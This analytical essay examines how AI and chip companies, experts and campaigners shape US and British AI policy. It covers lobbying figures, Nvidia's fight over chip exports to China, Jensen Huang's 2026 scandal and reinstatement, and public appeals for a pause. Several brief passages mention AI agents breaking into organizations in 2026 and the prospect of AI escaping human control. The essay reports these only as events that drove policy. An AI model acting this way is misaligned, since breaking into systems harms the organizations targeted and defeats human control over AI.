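American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent the most of any big technology company in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives figures for three more companies, and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives earlier figures for Google and Microsoft.

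| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | $1.97 million |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million | $1.08 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million | $0.83 million |
| Nvidia | July–September | $2.15 million | $0.72 million |
| Anthropic | July–September | $2.11 million | $0.70 million |
| OpenAI | July–September | $1.53 million | $0.51 million |

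The older companies still spend more on lobbying, but the newer ones are catching up. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Nvidia then spent more than three times as much in one quarter as in all of 2024.

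Infobae also cites an estimate by the watchdog group POGO that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a total of $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, although the companies' own figures add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, which also covers state legislatures and some appeals to the public, while the other two use the narrower definition in the lobbying law. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of their figures.

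Lobbying reports leave out much of what companies do to gain influence. The spending figures exclude campaign donations, gifts, and grants to think tanks and universities. A person counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who occasionally sees the president doesn't have to register. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company's report can list a bill without showing whether the company supported it. For example, Anthropic listed a chip export bill and child safety rules, and OpenAI listed antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

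Even complete spending figures would be a poor guide to who wins. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Wealthy groups were often on both sides, and most attempts to change policy failed regardless of who paid for them. In AI policy, Anthropic spends about as much on lobbying as Nvidia and supports binding rules, though some of these would also hamper its competitors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, overlooked this when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

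### How companies could capture AI policy

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this can happen without bribery. Officials who hear mostly from developers may come to see problems as developers do. Frontier AI has all three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) links to a higher risk of capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies have most of the resources.

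In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence over academics, and nine its control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies. The experts worried most that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily.

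These numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, so they don't show how well it works. An expert can see that companies pay for academic research without knowing whether any rule changed as a result. The seventeen experts all work on AI policy, so they are likely to share sources and assumptions. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office, when a chief executive's friendship with the president mattered less to AI policy.

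Researchers can measure influence more directly by comparing what companies asked for with what officials wrote. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Agencies changed their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. Businesses may simply have sent more useful comments, though, and none of the rules was about AI.

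The evidence on European AI rules is thinner. A paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022, and that *TIME* published in 2023, argued that the company's general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament later approved left out earlier wording that might have classified them as high-risk. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same thing, and some legislators may have held that view without being lobbied. When independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2024 and 2025, they held separate workshops with the companies that make such models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected that other participants had fewer chances to speak. This is evidence of unequal access, but measuring its effect would require comparing successive drafts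 with each group's requests.

Groups besides developers would try to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, while teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might want rules that protect them from AI. If these groups captured the regulator, its rules would be too strict rather than too weak.

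### How Huang won over Trump

Jensen Huang used to consider government affairs trivial, two former employees said in a *New York Times* article that Telegraph India republished as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. That changed when the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Huang traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and found allies in the White House. In July he argued for the sales in an Oval Office meeting with Trump, and within days the administration reversed the decision.

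Huang also seems to have changed Trump's opinion of Nvidia. Trump said that month that he had thought of breaking the company up "before I learned the facts here" (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump who wanted to split*). Aides had told Trump that competitors would need years to catch up. If so, Nvidia was partly protected by its importance, as Lindblom would have expected.

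Officials gave other reasons for allowing the H20. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that they linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. They also hoped to keep China reliant on American chips, which was Huang's argument. He may have persuaded them, or he may have given them a respectable reason for a deal they already wanted.

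Nvidia won twice more that year. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American buyers purchase advanced chips before Chinese buyers. With White House support, Nvidia lobbied to keep it out of the annual defense bill, and congressional leaders dropped it. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat him, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. In December, Trump approved H200 sales to China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.

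A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 set the terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers. Officials would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. The buyers had to screen their own customers, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

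Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, or 26%. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* takes these figures from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released in November. Running the approved chips would take over 600 megawatts, not counting cooling. About 31% of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are now on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

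Hardly any of the chips arrived. In July a Commerce official told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and Nvidia later stopped them. If Senator Elizabeth Warren meant these licenses when she said that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China", she was wrong. One likely reason for the low sales, which access to Trump could not change, is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Its regulators had already discouraged purchases of some Nvidia products in 2025.

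### The scandal and Huang's return

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought many Nvidia chips and already faced allegations of helping restricted ones reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November. He resigned four days later, after a report of another with an Nvidia executive.

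Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, but it reinstated him on 23 November. Between those dates, Trump urged the board, publicly and privately, to rehire him. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards, according to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*. Huang told senators that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the directors (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*). The directors had other reasons to reconsider, since Nvidia's value had collapsed and many employees and investors had signed a petition for Huang's return.

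In a post quoted in Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump după ce Jensen Huang a fost repus*, Trump defended his intervention by arguing that the country needed Huang at Nvidia for the sake of the American economy. He also called Huang a great patriot and a national treasure. Nvidia's importance and Huang's friendship with Trump both gave Trump reason to intervene, and he could have used the economy as an excuse to help a friend, so the case can't show which mattered more.

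Huang then answered questions under oath, for more than 11 hours in a closed session with House members on 1 December and in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The table groups the main claims by the evidence for them. It draws on Lau and colleagues, The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, and Warren's opening statement, as reproduced in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

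| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Trump pressed Nvidia to take Huang back | Trump says so, and Nvidia confirms that senior officials advised the board | How much staff and investors also influenced the board |
| Smugglers got Nvidia chips into China | Huang testified that he believes they did | How many chips, and who at Nvidia knew |
| Nvidia sold chips to customers it expected to divert them | Several lawmakers suspect it | Huang denies it under oath |
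| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials reportedly concluded that she did | China denies it, and the evidence is secret |
| Commerce went easy on Megaspeed to help Nvidia | By the *Times*' account, its agents gave up the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them | Commerce says it followed procedure, and the Justice Department took over the case |
| Nvidia bought the H200 decision with gifts | Warren cites $2 million in donations and a $25 million pledge for the White House ballroom | No public evidence of an exchange |

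Warren also pointed out that Trump owns Nvidia stock. Huang said he had not known this and did not believe Trump expected anything in return for getting him reinstated. The stock gives Trump a financial reason to help Nvidia, but he has supported the whole AI industry, including companies in which nobody has accused him of holding shares.

### The case for selling the chips

None of this settles whether the H200 decision was good policy. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. If Nvidia leaves China, Huawei gets a protected home market, so it can improve its chips, lower its costs and later compete abroad. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against supporters of tighter limits, and says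 it still holds after Huang's disgrace. Revenue from China also pays for research that helps Nvidia stay ahead.

Supporters of export limits reply that the chips would help China's armed forces as well as its companies. Gregory Allen, who used to work on AI weapons at the Pentagon, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had already reached China, including some that went to military research organizations. He added that China has trouble making comparable chips because it can't buy the best manufacturing equipment. After a classified briefing in April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees said in a House Intelligence Committee statement (2026) that export controls had strengthened the American lead.

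The two sides disagree partly about what limits Huawei. If it can't sell all the chips it makes, Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei and slow it down. If it already sells every chip its suppliers can make, as Allen's point about equipment suggests, Nvidia's sales mainly add to China's total computing power. The expected date of AGI matters too. Losing the Chinese market would hurt Nvidia over a decade or more, while extra chips could help Chinese developers within months. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 therefore has more reason to oppose the sales than someone who expects it in 2050.

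### The chip bills of December 2026

Congress had wanted to limit chip sales before Megaspeed was widely known. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, soon after the H200 decision, to give Congress a say over chip exports similar to its say over arms sales (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). His committee approved a version in January by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill then did not advance for months. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported at the time that many Republicans privately disliked the sales but avoided criticizing Trump.

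According to Eastland, by 4 December 2026 the leaders of both chambers of Congress and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put three chip measures into the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed one every year for over half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would now ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would limit sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML, after talks with allied governments.

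This is roughly what Culpepper's theory predicts. Nvidia won in 2025, when few people were paying attention, and was losing a year later to many of the same legislators. Given the vote in January, the scandal probably changed few minds about chips, but it made silence more embarrassing for Republicans and gave their leaders a reason to act. It was not the only cause. Republicans also wanted to settle the terms before Democrats took over Congress the following January, and the evidence of smuggling had become much stronger.

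Companies still did fairly well on the details. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped ASML and others from servicing certain machines in China, while the new one lets them apply for permission. The ban in the AI Overwatch Act starts one generation above the H200, the chip that Huang had persuaded Trump to allow. Trump had already said he opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly turn his stated policy on chip sales into law, though he could then no longer drop that policy in negotiations with Beijing.

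Nvidia has also made a concession on tracking chips. An industry group that Nvidia belongs to had called the technology untested and possibly infeasible. Days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install software that can locate its chips. The concession also gives Nvidia a chance to make its own product the standard way to comply.

### Advisers and the need for expertise

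Most lobbying of a president goes through advisers, who decide which arguments and people reach him. David Sacks, who was still Trump's AI czar when Huang began his campaign, became one of Huang's allies. In January 2026, Sacks publicly opposed the AI Overwatch Act and endorsed a post that said it would weaken Trump's position against China, according to ArcaMax. The post also blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff, although 15 other Republicans had joined Mast in sponsoring it.

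The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks himself still held at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. The White House had granted him ethics waivers, and he denied using his position for personal gain. An adviser without such investments might have given the same advice, since many people who have worked in technology believe American chips should dominate the world market. Trump may also have chosen Sacks because the two already agreed.

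Disagreements between advisers are better evidence that advisers matter. On 16 November 2026, Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if Huang returned to Nvidia. The same day, the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese developers' use of restricted chips abroad. According to Eastland, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed it to do so. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, soon canceled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Huang's friendship with Trump helped him get his job back but did not stop officials with other priorities from tightening the rules on his products.

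Access can also improve policy. Few officials know how chips perform or how AI models behave, and most people who do work for the companies that make them, so a president who refused to meet anyone with a financial interest in AI would lose access to most of the people who understand it. If Trump believed he could create competition for Nvidia by splitting it up, he needed someone to explain the market to him. Companies can also report dangers they find in each other's products, as Amazon reportedly did with Anthropic's Mythos.

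But companies are less reliable sources on questions whose answers could cost them sales. In November 2025 Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China. Its general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list five months earlier, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang testified that he learned of this later and couldn't recall when. A chip designer may also know surprisingly little about where its chips end up. Allen told NPR that when he met Nvidia's export control executives in 2025, they had not read news reports describing how smugglers could get around their safeguards.

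Officials can make up for this by asking competitors and independent researchers the same questions, or by hiring more technical staff. Wei and colleagues recommend building that expertise in government and adopting stricter transparency and ethics rules. Licensing records are normally confidential, so the public could not see which Chinese companies had received approval until Mast used a special power to release the list, six months after the period it covers.

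## Warnings from experts, company leaders and employees

Officials can ask independent researchers to check a company's claims, but researchers and company employees also issue warnings on their own initiative. They have no vote in Congress and usually much less money than the companies, so their influence depends on changing decision-makers' beliefs about questions such as whether AI could escape human control, whether a politician can say so in public and still be taken seriously, and what a government could do about it.

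### How policy windows open

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments ignore some problems for years and then suddenly act on them. He thought they act only when an accident or a striking statistic has convinced people that there is a problem, specialists have a workable solution, and the public mood and the people in office favor action. A "policy window" then opens, often only briefly. People who have been promoting a solution, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, use the window to present it as the answer to the problem. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies this theory to AI.

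Experts prepare proposals in advance so that one is ready when the government is willing to act. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that in any year there is a 40% chance of an incident that alarms officials, a 50% chance that the government is receptive, and a 20% chance that somebody has a workable proposal. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4%. Experts can't do much about the first two chances, but having a workable proposal ready raises the third to 100% and the chance of all three to 20%.

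In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that in October more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024, expect an "AI Chernobyl" that kills many people and makes Trump negotiate directly with Xi Jinping. They told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States could not yet verify that China had stopped.

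The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 created a smaller opportunity to pass AI safety laws. The lead sponsors of three state laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The sponsors already had laws that other states could copy.

An alarmed government may still adopt a policy that addresses a different problem. Schiff studied 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020. Most of the events and statistics in them concerned economic growth or competition with other countries, and broad statements about ethics often led to no specific proposal. Similarly, Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models covers only their ability to carry out cyber operations. Kingdon's theory can't predict which solution will be adopted, and policy windows are much easier to identify after a law has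 passed than before.

### Whether public worry needs expert approval

Some people who worry about AI think public fear will change little unless scientists and officials consider it reasonable. In their view, officials who think the fear is confused, and who don't expect voters to punish them for ignoring it, will put growth and national security first. An unsourced story about Barack Obama illustrates the argument. Late in his presidency, he supposedly asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how AI might escape human control, and decided the threat was not immediate enough to need attention.

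Obama's public remarks are consistent with the story but don't confirm it. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, published excerpts from a 2016 interview in which Obama said he had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about people who might use AI to break into computer systems. He also thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", according to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Few voters were worried about superintelligence in 2016, so his remarks don't show how a president responds when the public is alarmed but experts are calm.

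Genetically modified crops are a better test. European governments restricted them from the late 1990s because the public disliked them, although most scientists thought the approved crops were as safe as ordinary ones. By contrast, companies still produce fossil fuels in huge quantities despite both public concern and expert warnings. One likely reason for the difference is that Europe could do without a new crop at little immediate cost, while whole economies already ran on oil and coal. Nobody depends on AGI yet, but investors have already spent enormous sums trying to build it.

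There is little research on who leads the debate about AI. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found preliminary signs that academics, not politicians, were leading it. However, academics write many such articles, and leading a debate doesn't necessarily change policy. A statistical analysis of American messages about AI found that public attention rose before policymakers' attention only when the public discussed the economy, not when it discussed ethics.

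### The case for a mass campaign

The Nation's *Freeze AI!*, which Garrison Lovely adapted from his book on the AI industry, argues that people worried about AI have relied too much on complicated proposals and private influence. He wants them to copy the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About two years later, an estimated one million people rallied in New York for a freeze. By December 1983, 24% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, nearly four times the share in July. That survey began days after about 100 million people watched a television film about nuclear war. In October 2026, by comparison, 3% of voters named AI data centers the most important issue.

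The movement never won a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a symbolic resolution in 1983, but the next year Ronald Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed a freeze. Reagan had nevertheless started to talk about peace, and both countries later cut their arsenals by more than 80%. Lovely partly credits the movement. Rothman (2026) recalls in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

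The movement's contribution is hard to judge because the first treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, after the movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader. The movement also had many elite supporters, including retired admirals and Catholic bishops, so it isn't evidence that a mass campaign works without elite support.

A group called Irreplaceable is trying something similar. It called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 to "Freeze AI Now", and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. In December the group began a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Most of the group's partners are on the political left,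 which could become a weakness. The nuclear freeze began with support from both parties, and one of its founders later regretted tying it to politicians who mainly wanted to oppose Reagan.

Both sides can say in advance what would count against their view. If Congress passed strict rules under public pressure while most experts and officials still thought them unnecessary, the case for persuading elites first would be weaker. The case for mass campaigns would be weaker if protests grew for years and the government acted only after private briefings.

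So far, the influence of public opinion seems to depend on the kind of policy. The Trump administration apparently took up pre-release reviews more because of Mythos than because of public opinion, but residents have blocked data centers without waiting for experts to agree. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that public anger about many different harms may produce rules that slow companies down, while a government that recognizes a threat to human survival might attempt a treaty with China.

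### What lawmakers respond to

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best experiment on persuading lawmakers about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of those in the United States. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error. Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it.

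Compared with the background message, expert information raised this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The difference was too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the background message, about 13% would have responded to a story. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that messages about ethics and messages about competition worked equally well in both parties. Offices in states without AI laws engaged more, and so did legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The legislatures that most need outside help may therefore be the hardest to reach.

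A click shows that a message got a legislator's attention, but doesn't show that it changed their mind. In a separate experiment on public spending for childcare, stories sometimes reduced legislators' support. The emails were also sent a year before ChatGPT was released, when legislators might have received very few messages about AI.

In December 2021 the same researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines the survey with case studies of state laws and finds broad support for AI regulation in both parties. With 129 answers, sampling error alone would be up to 9 percentage points. The bigger problem is that the 2% who replied were probably more interested in AI than the rest. The case studies suggest that academics helped keep the subject bipartisan because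 both parties trusted them. Keeping it bipartisan became harder as lobbying grew and AI became part of existing party disputes.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for regulation among local officials rose markedly in both parties between 2022 and 2023, though many felt unprepared to deal with AI. The release of ChatGPT, new warnings from company leaders and many bills all came in those two years, so the surveys can't separate their effects.

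### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, has tried to persuade lawmakers one at a time. It asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI, says superintelligence would compromise national security, and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. García Martínez, who led the briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentary staff and some members warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues, and signing looked less risky.

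The results come from ControlAI's own counts. By May 2026, its campaign had 125 signatories, with 93 in the two houses of the UK Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. These figures appear in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), an assessment by members of an allied group who declare a conflict of interest. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) adds that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March.

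The assessment calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British history, but its own figures support a more modest claim. ControlAI gained about six Westminster signatories a month, while a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership gained about seven and the Big Ask, a climate campaign that started in 2005, gained about ten. ControlAI had only about three people working on the campaign, and its subject was much less familiar. Signing the Big Ask's motion also committed a member to very little.

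These campaigns offer some mixed evidence on how much mass pressure influences politicians. ControlAI's supporters in Britain sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which the assessment credits with only 5 to 10 signatures. Most of the rest came from direct contact with ControlAI's staff, though the emails may have helped indirectly by making politicians more willing to meet. The Big Ask, however, got around 200,000 people to write to their representatives, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

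ControlAI has changed what Parliament discusses. Its supporters held two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 eleven members of the Commons proposed giving ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centers or AI systems. One of them, Alex Sobel, later introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The government still has not introduced the frontier AI bill that Labour promised. ControlAI mostly meets members without government posts. According to the assessment, it has had only about one meeting with a minister, while the AI industry has had at least 530.

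Signatories may also want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that she wanted guardrails on superintelligence. She also wanted serious investment in British AI, because the country relies on American and Chinese models. A minister could meet the second demand alone by spending more on AI development.

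### Public appeals from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer did so. Leaders and employees of the companies joined later appeals, most of which made requests that were easier to accept than a pause.

| Appeal | Who made it | What it asked for |
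|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and executives, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Governments and others should treat extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists and public figures, including Steve Bannon and Meghan Markle | A ban until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it |
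| Employee letter, July 2026 | 1,224 employees of frontier developers | US support for an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Outside evaluators inside companies, coordination on pace, and international cooperation |

The extinction statement was easy to sign because it was a single sentence that proposed no policy. It helped make the worry respectable. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her main annual speech that September, and ControlAI still opens its own statement with it. Its effect on policy is less clear. Rishi Sunak announced his AI safety summit eight days after the statement came out, but he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before it, and they may have persuaded him in person. Ted Lieu, apparently the only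 sitting legislator to sign, later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, but he has a computer science degree and was already interested in AI.

The heads of the leading developers did not sign the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on what several of them were trying to build. Representative Don Beyer endorsed it, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence came almost a year later, after AI agents had broken into several organizations. The idea of a ban may have come from the statement, but the break-ins may have prompted the bill.

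Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the employees asked governments only to prepare the means of slowing development, without saying that anyone should slow down yet. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign the same letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* puts the number of signatories in the thousands, which is too high.

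Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September and used the employees' phrase in its title. Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat. Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei.

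### What the warnings changed

American lawmakers had begun to talk differently about AI before most of these appeals. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, and the Republican Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects these remarks and contrasts them with the Senate's plans that week to stop states from regulating AI. The hearing was four months before the superintelligence statement, so the statement can't have caused the change.

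Political rhetoric has changed more than the law. In September 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill that insiders considered the only realistic chance to pass one before the midterms, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. No law passed before the midterms, and in December AP found no clear agreement in Congress on what one should contain. Experts have had more success in the states. The expert report behind California's SB 53, for example, fits Kingdon's account of a proposal that is ready when a political opportunity arises.

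Companies have mostly made promises that nobody can enforce. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 was also voluntary. Amodei's evaluators may be more useful than a written promise, because outsiders can report what they see. But a company can still limit what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report.

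No company has committed to slowing down regardless of what its rivals do. Even companies that all wanted to slow down would find it hard to do so together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. They would probably need the government's permission, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI through regulation.

### Whether company leaders warn out of self-interest

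The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had two kinds of supporters. Baptists objected to drinking, and bootleggers wanted less competition. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, arguing that some company heads were bootleggers who wanted rules to protect them from start-ups and free, openly published models. Andreessen has his own financial interest in lighter rules.

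Some of the executives' behavior supports him. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI systems, yet OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Europe and opposed California's SB 1047. Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause within weeks of setting up his own AI company. A slowdown that applies to every company also tends to keep the leaders ahead.

But Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, months before he helped found OpenAI, when he had no AI company to protect. People with less to gain give similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later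 let former employees keep their shares. Many of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter own shares too, which a slowdown could make less valuable.

The rules also don't fit Andreessen's theory well. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main duties on large developers, so they raise costs for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for small start-ups. In September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Its critics can reply that a company facing several state laws may prefer one national law that it helped write.

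An executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer rules that suit the company, so proof of self-interest doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Officials can ask scientists who don't work for developers about the danger. They can better judge an executive's motives by looking at the details of the rules the company supports, especially rules that would burden it more than its rivals. One example would be a compulsory government review that took longer for more capable models. Anthropic would currently have the most to lose from such a review because its model leads a widely cited index.
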